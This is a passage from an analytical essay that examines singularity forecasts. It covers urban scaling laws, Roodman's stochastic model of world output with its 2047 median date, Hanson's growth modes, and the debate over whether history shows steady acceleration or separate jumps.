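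I don't think this conclusion follows from the equation. The proportionality holds only if Y0 and E stay the same, but then nothing has been reset and the city is still on its way to the original singularity. In the example, an innovation in year 100 that brought growth back to 2% a year would put the next singularity 251 years after it, as far away as the first one was at the start. With b and E/R unchanged, the intervals get shorter only if each innovation leaves the city growing faster than the previous one did, and the equation gives no reason to expect that.

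The direct evidence comes from one city, New York. Bettencourt and colleagues plotted the growth rate of its metropolitan area from 1780 to 2004 and found successively shorter periods of accelerating growth, separated by brief slowdowns. They fitted a singularity date to each period. The time to that date was shorter for periods that began with a larger population, in line with b = 1.09.

This is weak evidence for two reasons. First, with b = 1.09, a tenfold increase in population shortens the cycle by only 19%, and singularity dates fitted to short stretches of data are usually off by much more than that. Second, New York's growth slowed over the longer record. The population of what are now its five boroughs grew by about 3.8% a year in the nineteenth century and 0.8% in the twentieth, and growth still slowed when the suburbs are included.

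Bettencourt and colleagues also cite accelerating waves of technology and the growth of world population. Their evidence for the waves comes from Kurzweil's book, so it has the same problems as his list of milestones. The growth rate of world population had been falling for four decades by 2007.

### Do the exponents depend on how researchers measure them?

Cities have no obvious edge. Bettencourt and colleagues used metropolitan areas, defined by where people commute to work. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015) varied the commuting and density thresholds used to define a city, and drew thousands of alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales. They concluded that population size alone isn't enough to describe or predict the state of a city.

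Hanley, Lewis and Ribeiro (2016), in *Rural to Urban Population Density Scaling of Crime and Property Transactions*, found that population density explained crime and property sales in 573 parliamentary constituencies far better than population did. This is weak evidence about cities, because officials draw constituencies to contain similar numbers of voters, so their populations vary too little to explain much.

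City size accounts for 96% of the variation in total US wages, but mostly because larger cities have more people to pay. It accounts for only about 22% of the variation in wages per person and about 10% of the variation in patents per person, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

In 2011 the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed income and output in US cities and found that the data couldn't distinguish a power law from other curves, including a logarithm. If income per person rises with the logarithm of population, the growth term becomes N·ln N instead of N^b, and by Osgood's criterion the population stays finite at every date, so there is no singularity. In 2016 Jorge Leitão and colleagues fitted five statistical models to 15 data sets and found that their conclusions about whether b differed from 1 depended heavily on how they modelled the scatter around the line.

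### Following one city through time

The growth equation describes how a single city changes, but the exponents come from comparing different cities in the same year. The exponent across cities can be very different from the exponent for a single city as it grows. Suppose one city has a million people on 400 square kilometres, and another has four million on 800. Comparing them gives b = 0.5 for land area, even if each city always doubles its area when its own population doubles (b = 1).

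Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found this pattern in real data. Across 19 cities, the scaling exponent b for built-up area was between 0.5 and 0.7, but within most individual cities area grew in proportion to population, sometimes with a change of slope. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, followed traffic delays in individual US cities and found varied behaviour with no common law.

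Marquis and Barthelemy used yearly wage data on 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Comparing cities in a single year gave b = 1.13, and this hardly changed over the period. Following individual cities over time gave an average b between 4 and 5.

That gap looks like a refutation, but most of it probably comes from a trend that all cities share. Inflation and new technology raise wages everywhere, whether or not a city grows. In 2020 Bettencourt and other colleagues worked out that, in a simple case:

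exponent within a city ≈ b + (shared growth rate of wages per person)/(growth rate of the city's population)

If wages per person rise by 4% a year everywhere and a city's population grows by 1% a year, the city's exponent is 1.13 + 4, or about 5.1. Marquis and Barthelemy argue that such large values are an artefact of assuming that a city's prefactor, its version of Y0, stays fixed.

According to Marquis and Barthelemy, a 2020 study of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities tried to remove the shared trend. It found that the exponents within cities then clustered around the cross-city value for economic output but not for the length of the water network. The cross-city law may therefore hold over time for some quantities. But a singularity requires a city's own growth to raise its income per person, and nobody has shown this for cities in general.

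### Asymptotic burnout

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) extends the argument to whole civilisations. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the world into one "global city", whose productivity and energy use would also grow faster than its population (b above 1). Innovations would have to come faster and faster, until people could no longer produce the next one in time. They call the resulting collapse asymptotic burnout.

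The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises the danger and gives up unlimited growth for stability. Wong and Bartlett cite the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as a small example. They propose that all advanced civilisations either collapse or stop expanding, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them.

Wong and Bartlett say that there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis and that it depends on three assumptions: the city growth equation is correct, contacts between people cause b to be above 1, and the same equation applies to a connected world and to alien societies. The first assumption is doubtful for the reasons above. The third also conflicts with the population record, since world population growth has slowed throughout the internet era.

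Their timetable also depends on the unstated assumption that the population rises by the same number of people in each cycle. They say that for b between 1 and 2 the intervals between innovations add up to an infinite time, so a civilisation could in principle keep going for ever, while for b above 2 the total is finite. If the population instead doubles in each cycle, the total is finite for any b above 1. With b = 1.2 and a first interval of 50 years, for example, the intervals add up to less than 400 years.

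Wong and Bartlett suggest that AI systems could push b above 2, because machines don't share people's limits on attention. But b is already 2 when everyone is in contact with everyone else, so removing those limits could raise b only to 2. Going higher would require something other than contacts between pairs.

Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) reply in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that collapse and stability aren't the only likely outcomes. They think Wong and Bartlett underestimate the chance that a civilisation keeps growing, with periods of reorganisation.

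### Three singularities at once?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) hypothesize in *Save 2050*, an August preprint, that AI, urban-economic and environmental singularities may arrive in the same period. In their account, large cities drive economic growth, technology is both a cause and a result of that growth, and the energy it uses pushes the climate and ecosystems towards tipping points. They call the overlap between the AI and urban singularities "plausible—though not established".

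They offer no equations, data or estimated dates for the overlap. They also acknowledge that the three events are different kinds of things. Only the urban one is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense.

Quantities become infinite at the same time if each speeds up the others, as in the coupled equations for population and technology. AI and economic growth might have that relationship. Environmental damage, however, would tend to slow the economy, so it is more likely to delay an urban singularity than to make it coincide with the others.

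Most of the paper describes a proposed platform that would collect forecasts from people and AI systems and combine them into possible futures. Zhang and colleagues chose 2050 as the platform's horizon, but they don't calculate that any of the three singularities would happen by then.

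## What does a statistical model of 12,000 years of economic output predict?

Researchers who fitted singularity dates to population, milestones and cities gave margins of error that ignored the role of chance in history. In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a growth model that includes chance and fitted it to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, GWP has a 50% chance of becoming infinite by 2047. He posted the paper on a preprint server in May 2026, and growth in the seven years since his data end provides a test of the model.

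Roodman starts from a distinction the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew between two ways of forecasting. Forecasters who take an "inside view" reason from the details of the case. World population growth is slowing and US income per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, so on the inside view world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less. Forecasters who take an "outside view" look at what has usually happened in the past, whatever the reasons. Roodman wanted an outside view of how the growth rate changes as the world economy gets bigger.

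### Why an ordinary fit gives no sound margin of error

Fitting a curve by least squares treats each data point as the curve plus a separate error, so it assumes that a plague lowers one point without affecting later ones. But in a growing economy, a shock affects everything that follows. Suppose an epidemic in year 50 of the worked example (y = 100/(100 − t)) cuts the level from 2 to 1.8. Growth resumes from the lower level and at a lower rate, so by year 90 the level is 6.4 instead of 10, and the singularity moves from year 100 to about year 106.

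Kremer's regression avoids part of the problem by predicting each growth rate from the population at the start of the period. But it adds only one error per period, whether the period lasts ten years or thousands. Two five-year steps with random errors aren't equivalent to one ten-year step with a random error, because the first error changes the expected growth in the second step. The method is therefore inconsistent when the data are unevenly spaced.

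Roodman instead adds a tiny random shock at every instant. The shocks accumulate and feed into later growth, so the same equation applies to both the 5,000 years between his first two data points and the nine years between his last two.

### The equation

Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

- The term s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth law, in which the growth rate rises with the level.
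- The term δ·Y is a constant percentage drift. It is negative if knowledge and equipment wear out.
- The last term is noise. dW is a random step that averages zero, and σ sets its size.

If s is zero, the equation reduces to exponential growth with noise, which Roodman tests as the alternative.

He chose the form of the noise because it makes the equation solvable. Without noise or drift, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. With both, X = Y^(−B) follows this equation:

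dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

The constants a, b and c are combinations of s, B, δ and σ. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and economists later used it to model interest rates. GWP is infinite when X reaches zero. In one of the solutions X then stays at zero, and in another it bounces back. Roodman tried both, and the first fitted better in every case.

He then chose the parameters by maximum likelihood:

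1. Convert each GWP figure to X.
2. For each pair of neighbouring dates, use Feller's solution to calculate how probable the later X was, given the earlier one. The solution is an infinite sum of products of gamma densities, which a computer can add up quickly.
3. Convert that probability density back from X to GWP.
4. Add up the logarithms over all pairs, and search for the parameters that make the total as large as possible.

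On simulated histories with a known B of 0.55, this method's estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's. Roodman points out that his method was bound to be more precise here, because he generated the histories with his own model.

### The data

The series has 36 values, all in 1990 dollars. It starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. GWP reaches $78 billion in the year 1, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019.

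Before 1500, income per person in the series never exceeds $551, so the early figures are mostly population estimates. For dates between Maddison's benchmarks, Roodman assumes that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. He gives the oldest values about a third as much weight as modern ones.

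### A median date of 2047

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. He mildly prefers the last.

| Data | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 |

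He starts in 10,000 BCE because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language. He drops most of the yearly figures because ups and downs around a trend could bias B downward.

The second choice is debatable, and it moves the date by 26 years. Yearly figures show that growth varies little from one year to the next, which makes it harder to attribute the lack of acceleration since 1950 to chance. In the preferred fit, the noise in 2019 is about 10 percentage points of growth a year, whereas actual yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019.

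A hand calculation reproduces the date of 2047. The drift is negligible, so the wait until X reaches zero is X0/(a·G), where X0 is the value of X in 2019 and G is a gamma-distributed random variable with mean 23.8. X0/a is about 651 years and the median of G is about 23.4, so the median wait is about 27.8 years, which ends in 2047. In 90% of simulated futures, the explosion comes between about 2039 and 2059.

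*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account, gives a median of 2047 with a 95% range of 16 years either side. That range covers only the uncertainty in the median that comes from imprecise parameters, and does not include the spread of simulated futures.

In the model, the probability that GWP never explodes is about 10^-69. To avoid exploding, the economy would have to shrink about a millionfold, to roughly $69 million a year, below which the negative drift outweighs growth. The estimated drift is −0.003% a year, with a standard error of 0.013%, so the true drift could easily be positive, which would make the probability exactly zero. If it were two standard errors below the estimate, the probability would be about 10^-47. These probabilities all assume that the model is right, and the chance that it is wrong is far larger than any of them.

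### How well does it fit?

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, so it looks like a typical outcome. But he chose the parameters to make the actual history probable, and the simulated histories vary widely. By a rough calculation from the fitted values, 90% of them explode between about 1900 BCE and 7400 CE.

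A stricter test fits the model only to earlier data and predicts the next value. With data up to 1700, GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after the model was refitted to include the start of industrialisation. The four values since 1990 were all low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, high and low values would be mixed at random. Roodman's formal test on the preferred fit also finds that neighbouring percentiles are too alike to be independent (p = 0.007).

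The predicted date also gets later as data are added. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Extending the data to 2019 delayed it by 16 years, to 2047, much as Johansen and Sornette's population date moved when they added data. With the economist Brad De Long's estimates of GWP up to 2000, the median year was 2022, which has already passed.

Errors in the ancient data matter less. Multiplying the oldest figures by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, gives a predicted year of 2043. Dividing them by the same factors gives 2050.

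Roodman also fitted the model to other series:

| Series, from 10,000 BCE | B | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 |
| GWP per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 |
| French GDP per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 |

The projected singularity date for population is late because population growth has slowed so much since the 1960s. France represents the most advanced economies because it was nearly as advanced in both Roman and modern times and has good records, including wages paid to builders of Chartres Cathedral.

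The model fits the two income series badly. When started in 10,000 BCE, both fitted versions have a median explosion date before 6600 BCE, so they can't account for the thousands of years in which incomes barely changed. Roodman also considers the model less suitable for income because a society reinvests its total output, not its output per person.

### Growth since 2019

The fitted equation gives an expected growth rate for every level of GWP. The table compares the expected rate at the start of each period with the average growth that followed. The actual rates up to 2019 come from Roodman's data.

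| Period | Growth implied by the fit | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% a year | 0.04% a year |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32% | 0.25% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 2019–2026 | 7.1% | about 2.9% |

World output fell by about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021, and grew by about 3.5% in each of the next two years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) gives growth of 3.3% for 2024 and projects 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. In April 2026, the IMF cut its forecast for the year by 0.2 points, back to 3.1%, because of the war in the Middle East (CGTN, 2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes growth as steady but uneven, with demand for AI helping countries that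 supply the technology.

Together these figures put GWP about 22% above its 2019 level, or about $90 trillion in Roodman's units. The median simulated future reaches about $120 trillion by 2026. The smooth curve in his plain-language account reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Getting there from $90 trillion would require growth of about 17% a year for 11 years.

This shortfall doesn't statistically refute the model, because GWP is this low in 2026 in about one in six simulated futures, by a rough calculation with the fitted parameters. But the model allows for such a shortfall only because its noise is several times larger than the real variation in growth. Roodman acknowledges that the form of the noise, which he chose for convenience, may misstate how random economic history is.

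The 2047 date also depends on a starting economic growth rate of about 7%. With the same B of 0.55 but the actual rate of 2.9%, the smooth equation would put the singularity about 63 years away, in the late 2080s.

### Why steady growth has to be assumed

Most economists expect steady growth, partly because of a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956. In it, people reinvest part of output in capital, but labour and technology grow at constant rates set outside the model, so the economy settles into constant growth.

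In Roodman's model, people can reinvest output in every input, including technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If reinvestment also quadruples, the next generation adds four units to each input. Each input then reaches six units, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

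In this version, constant growth is possible only if the parameters satisfy one exact equation. Otherwise the economy explodes or decays. Roodman simulated two economies whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by 0.3%. One exploded after about 1,800 years, and the other dwindled.

Explosion can occur even if new ideas get harder to find. The parameter φ describes how the improvement from a given amount of research spending changes as technology advances. At φ = 0 the improvement stays the same, and at φ = −1 it halves each time technology doubles. Roodman adapted a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues and got a φ of about −3 for the United States since 1930. His simulated economy is unstable for any φ above −9, so −3 is far too high to prevent an explosion.

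That margin depends on population growing with output, which is doubtful now that richer societies have fewer children. If population instead grows at a fixed rate regardless of output, Roodman's equations with the same parameters produce an explosion only for φ above about −1.6. At −3, growth settles at a constant rate. The long-run GWP fit implies a φ of about 0.2, which would still lead to an explosion, but that value is an average over 12,000 years. If population and research have both changed as recent evidence suggests, steady modern growth therefore needs no special assumption about technology.

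### When resources run out

Natural resources have a small role in the main simulation. Their amount is fixed, and a 1% increase would raise output by 0.1%. The fixed supply slows growth a little but doesn't prevent the explosion.

In Roodman's other simulation, the one that ends in collapse, the stock of resources, R, renews itself at 0.1% a year, and production uses it up:

dR/dt = 0.001·R − 0.01·Y

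Resources accumulate while output is less than a tenth of the resource stock, and the extra resources bring the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. Once output passes that level, the stock shrinks, and the collapse comes during the explosion.

The collapse is so complete because depletion depends on output and barely on how much of the resource is left. If R falls to a thousandth of its former level while the other inputs stay the same, output only halves, so the economy keeps using the resource until none is left. In a real economy, scarce resources would become expensive, and people would use less or find substitutes. Roodman chose the renewal and depletion rates for illustration and didn't estimate them from data, so the simulation can't be used to predict whether or when a collapse might happen.

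### Roodman's own reading

Roodman reads the predicted infinity in 2047 mainly as a sign of long-run instability, and doesn't expect output to become infinite then. He accepts that the old pattern may have ended, and says it is hard to know whether the recent slowdown is permanent or a pause of a century or so.

Commenters on a forum copy of Open Philanthropy's post disagreed about the model's value. One called it a technical improvement to a "naive model" that adds nothing new about whether an explosion is coming, and pointed out that Kremer had changed his own model once richer people stopped having more children. Another thought the work valuable and was dismayed that almost nobody had discussed the resource collapse.

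The first reader's objection applies to the instability as well as the date. Any model with B above zero is unstable, so Roodman's reading depends on growth still speeding up as the economy gets bigger. GWP rose more than fivefold between 1970 and 2019. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have become about two and a half times as high, but it fell from 3.8% a year in the 1970s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

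## Does the historical record show steady acceleration or a few separate jumps?

In Roodman's model, a larger economy grows faster, and this one feedback applies to all 12,000 years. Many economic historians instead see slow growth for thousands of years, a jump when people took up farming, and another when industry arrived.

A single graph can show both patterns. In 1960 the ecologist Edward Deevey plotted a million years of world population on logarithmic scales. According to Roodman, Deevey's points lie near a straight line that heads for infinity around the present, but they also rise in waves that correspond to toolmaking, farming and industry.

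The two readings imply different forecasts. If growth has always accelerated, today's steady growth is an interruption, but if growth moves in jumps, steady growth is normal and could last a long time. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* adds that another jump could still come and could bring much faster growth.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson turned the jump reading into a formula. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated world output as a sum of terms that each grow at a constant percentage rate:

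Y = A1·e^(g1·t) + A2·e^(g2·t) + A3·e^(g3·t) + A4·e^(g4·t)

The slowest-growing term starts out largest. Each faster-growing term is negligible at first but eventually becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson uses "growth mode" for the period when one term dominates.

He also tried a version in which the change from one mode to the next can be sudden or gradual. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination. It joins two terms, x and y, as:

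(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the change sharper, and an a near zero stretches it out.

Hanson fitted both versions to 54 estimates of world output from 2 million BC to 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
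| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He fitted the logarithm of output and reported an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and became infinite in 2004.

Hanson's formulas each have eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbola has at most three. With 54 data points, a standard statistical penalty for the extra parameters wouldn't reverse a gap that large. But such penalties assume that errors at different dates are independent, and Hanson found that the main errors were fluctuations lasting about 500 to 1,500 years. His hyperbola also had no random shocks, which Roodman's later model allows.

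In the CES version, which Hanson prefers, the change to industry is hardly a jump. With the fitted a of 0.094, the industrial mode's share in setting the growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from about 1800 to 2230. The formula implies that growth was 2.5% a year in 1900 and 3.9% in 1960, is 5.7% now, and will approach 11%.

Growth since 2019 has averaged about 2.9%. The comparison is slightly unfair because Hanson's data come from the economist Brad De Long, who added an allowance for the value of new kinds of goods. That allowance adds roughly half a percentage point a year to growth in the twentieth century, so it explains only a small part of the gap. The sum of exponentials implies about 4.6% now, which is closer but also too high.

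Hanson tested the formulas by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and on De Long's figures it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the change to industry to about 2060.

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had, and that output would multiply by a similar factor before it arrived. The CES version gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the sum of exponentials gives about 2.6 weeks to 4 years. In the final version of the paper, from December 2000, Hanson describes a doubling time measured in days and says that the evidence "weakly suggests" such a mode within a century.

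The dates are equally imprecise. Hanson's estimates include 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 and 2162, depending on the model and on which earlier mode he used for comparison. The first three had already passed when he wrote. A reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people would have forgotten it by the time anyone could check.

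Roodman's more basic objection is that the formula, read literally, implies that farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors and became measurable only recently. At the fitted rate, the farming economy of 2 million BC would have produced less than 10^-600 of one person's food.

In Hanson's better interpretation, a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But then size determines when growth speeds up, as in the accelerating reading. If each mode were also a hundred times faster than the last and multiplied output by a similar factor, each would last about a hundredth as long. After a mode lasting 100 years, all later modes together would take about one more year. Roodman likewise points out that a continuing series of Hanson's revolutions would end in a singularity.

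### Where the early figures come from

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Kremer took his figures from the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), from Deevey, and from the United Nations. For hunter-gatherers, Deevey and the atlas multiplied the area people occupied by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers. With this method, the estimated population grows slowly as people spread to new continents, whether or not their technology improved.

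Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, wrote in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a decades-old book. He considers many of the early figures close to "armchair guesses". Hanson replaced Deevey's estimates, including the 125,000 people that Kremer uses for a million years ago, with a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and a separate estimate of about half a million in 750,000 BC.

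Estimates of world output before 1500 aren't an independent check on population estimates, because the output figures are mostly derived from population figures. De Long calculated early income per person from population growth, using a relationship between the two that seems to hold in poor societies. Roodman mostly assumed that people lived near subsistence. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also all rely heavily on the same atlas.

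Whether growth sped up between the start of farming and 1500 depends largely on the population in AD 1, which is uncertain. The table uses Kremer's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500, and varies only the AD 1 figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (Maddison) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
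| 300 million (high estimates) | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth speeds up with the atlas's figure, stays constant with Maddison's, and slows by almost half with the high estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defended the view that growth accelerated in the comments on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that a 1.5-fold error in this number would be enough to remove the acceleration, and that real errors could easily be larger.

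The figures improve only slowly after 1500. Garfinkel notes that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's current population differed by up to 15%.

### What archaeologists can add

Archaeologists also track population by collecting radiocarbon dates for charcoal, bones and other remains from a region and counting how many fall in each period. More people should leave more remains, but the counts need correcting because older remains are more likely to have decayed.

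In most of the regional series Garfinkel looked at, population rises in one large, short burst, which archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming. It then often stays flat or falls. Average growth over the few thousand years around each burst is about the same as the usual estimates for AD 1–1500, so these series show little sign that growth sped up steadily between the bursts and that period.

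*Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* compares radiocarbon dates with experts' estimates of when farming began in each region, on a near-global scale. It reports preliminary evidence of population declines after farming began.

The dates don't clearly support a jump in population growth when farming began either. Some archaeologists have used them to argue that early farmers and hunter-gatherers of the same period grew in number at the same long-term rate, about 0.04% a year. In Texas, hunter-gatherer populations seem to have grown in several waves with plateaus between them.

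Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates can measure changes in growth when people are also changing how they live and what they leave behind. He points out that the bursts come at different times in different regions, and that random shocks in a smoothly accelerating model produce similar bursts. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the dates are useless for choosing between steady acceleration and separate jumps.

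An earlier draft of Garfinkel's essay also relied on genetic estimates of population. These measure effective population size, which depends on genetic diversity. If one tribe wiped out and replaced another, diversity could fall while the number of people rose. After a commenter explained this, Garfinkel agreed that such data probably can't show how total population changed.

### Rerunning Kremer's regression

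Garfinkel tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, that until the twentieth century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He fitted this equation to population estimates from 10,000 BC onwards:

(dP/dt)/P = a·P^b

Here b is the scale exponent B, so b = 0 means exponential growth. He began with the oldest data and added later figures one at a time.

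When the data end before about 1750, the estimate of b is not significantly above zero, though it is significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. Kremer's clear result therefore depends on the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and everyone already agrees that growth sped up then.

The result is less clear when longer periods get more weight, as they arguably should. With this weighting, b is significantly above zero for most of the record, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that interval, b is again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

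These tests are weak evidence for jumps. Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5 includes zero, but its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, which would still lead to a singularity. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was often rejecting b = 1 when the question was whether b is above zero. Garfinkel agreed and said that only a value significantly below 0.5 would count against the hypothesis, a standard his interval doesn't meet.

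### How two jumps can pass for a hyperbola

Suppose an economy starts at size 1 and grows a hundredfold in each of three eras, at 0.01% a year in the first, 0.1% in the second and 1% in the third. The eras last 46,052, 4,605 and 461 years. Nothing in this economy makes growth depend on size.

Now draw the hyperbola y = [51,169/(51,169 − t)]², which has B = 0.5 and becomes infinite in year 51,169:

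| Year | Size, jumps | Size, hyperbola | Growth, jumps | Growth, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.004% |
| 46,052 | 100 | 100 | 0.01%, then 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 50,657 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.4% |
| 51,118 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% | 3.9% |

The two curves meet at the start, at both jumps and at the end. In between, the jumping economy is at most about 3.5 times as large as the hyperbola, which is hard to see on a graph that covers a factor of a million. With data points spread evenly over log size, a hyperbola accounts for about 99% of the variation in log size. A regression of log growth on log size gives B = 0.44 and accounts for 89% of the variation in log growth. Someone who trusted the fit would predict a singularity 51 years after the data end.

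The match is this close because the jumps are perfectly regular, and real jumps would fit less closely. But the example shows why close fits, such as the one Korotayev and Malkov found for world population, are poor evidence for a single feedback.

The example also weakens Ron Nielsen's argument against unified growth theory, Galor's account of a long stagnation followed by a sudden takeoff. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) concludes that population growth never stagnated, and *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) finds no takeoff in world output, because the reciprocals of the data lie near a straight line. Nielsen is right that slow early growth needn't mean stagnation, but figures as uncertain as those for AD 1 can't exclude a jump, especially a gradual one.

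The two curves are easier to tell apart by growth rate than by size. At the end of the example, the hyperbola's growth rate is almost four times the real rate. Roodman's fit shows a similar gap for the years since 2019.

### Was the Industrial Revolution a change of system?

Garfinkel leans towards a jump, mainly on the basis of economic history. He calls the Industrial Revolution a "phase transition", in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback began.

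In one version, from the economic historian Robert Allen, expanding trade made wages in England unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. This made it profitable in England, but not elsewhere, to invent machines that replaced workers and burned coal. Higher literacy and numeracy helped people improve the machines, and growth that had depended on trade began to depend on invention.

This account explains why the change happened in Britain rather than China, which had roughly 30 times as many people and should have been a strong candidate if ideas simply rose with population. Garfinkel cites estimates that between 1600 and 1840, industry's share of the Chinese economy fell by half and income per person fell by about a quarter.

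Growth rates also differ widely between modern countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. If institutions can hold one country back that much, something similar could have held back every country before 1700. Scarce energy may also have held growth back. Before coal, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, so the supply of land limited how much energy people could use.

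Christiano replied that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies is an argument for gradual change, unless there is a reason they all changed together. He also noted that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters and should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are best, in a way that a sum of three exponentials fits "terribly".

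Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, so data from after 1500 can't distinguish steady acceleration from separate jumps. Maize and potatoes from the Americas also make the data harder to interpret. They grew on land that suited neither rice nor wheat, and they help explain why population surged in both Europe and China. He thinks the surge in China came with little new technology.

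Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano but was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. His own model had underestimated output in 1820. He wanted an explicit statistical model of the jumps, because without one nobody can say how poorly the data must fit before the idea is rejected. He knew of no simple equation that produces jumps from the current state of an economy.

The economic historian Anton Howes offered a reason to distrust both the smooth curve and the one with jumps. An invention raises output quickly at first and then more slowly, as the tractor did once most farms had one. When many inventions arrive close together, their effects add up to smooth growth. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have shown in total output, because most people worked on farms. Total output can therefore look smooth while parts of the economy jump, and it can jump when a small,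 fast-growing sector becomes large.

Two other writers concede in their replies that the record is unclear. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that the data are a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, relied more on theory in a 2021 report on AI and growth, arguing that machines able to do research could restore the link from output to ideas.

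A decisive comparison would fit a smooth model and a jump model to the same data, with random shocks and measurement errors in both. Christiano expected Roodman's model to do better in such a test on China's population record, but he didn't run it. Hanson's comparison lacked realistic shocks, Garfinkel used ordinary regression errors, and Roodman's formal alternative was a constant growth rate for all of history. No test published since 2020 appears to have made the full comparison.

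### What a century of steady growth implies

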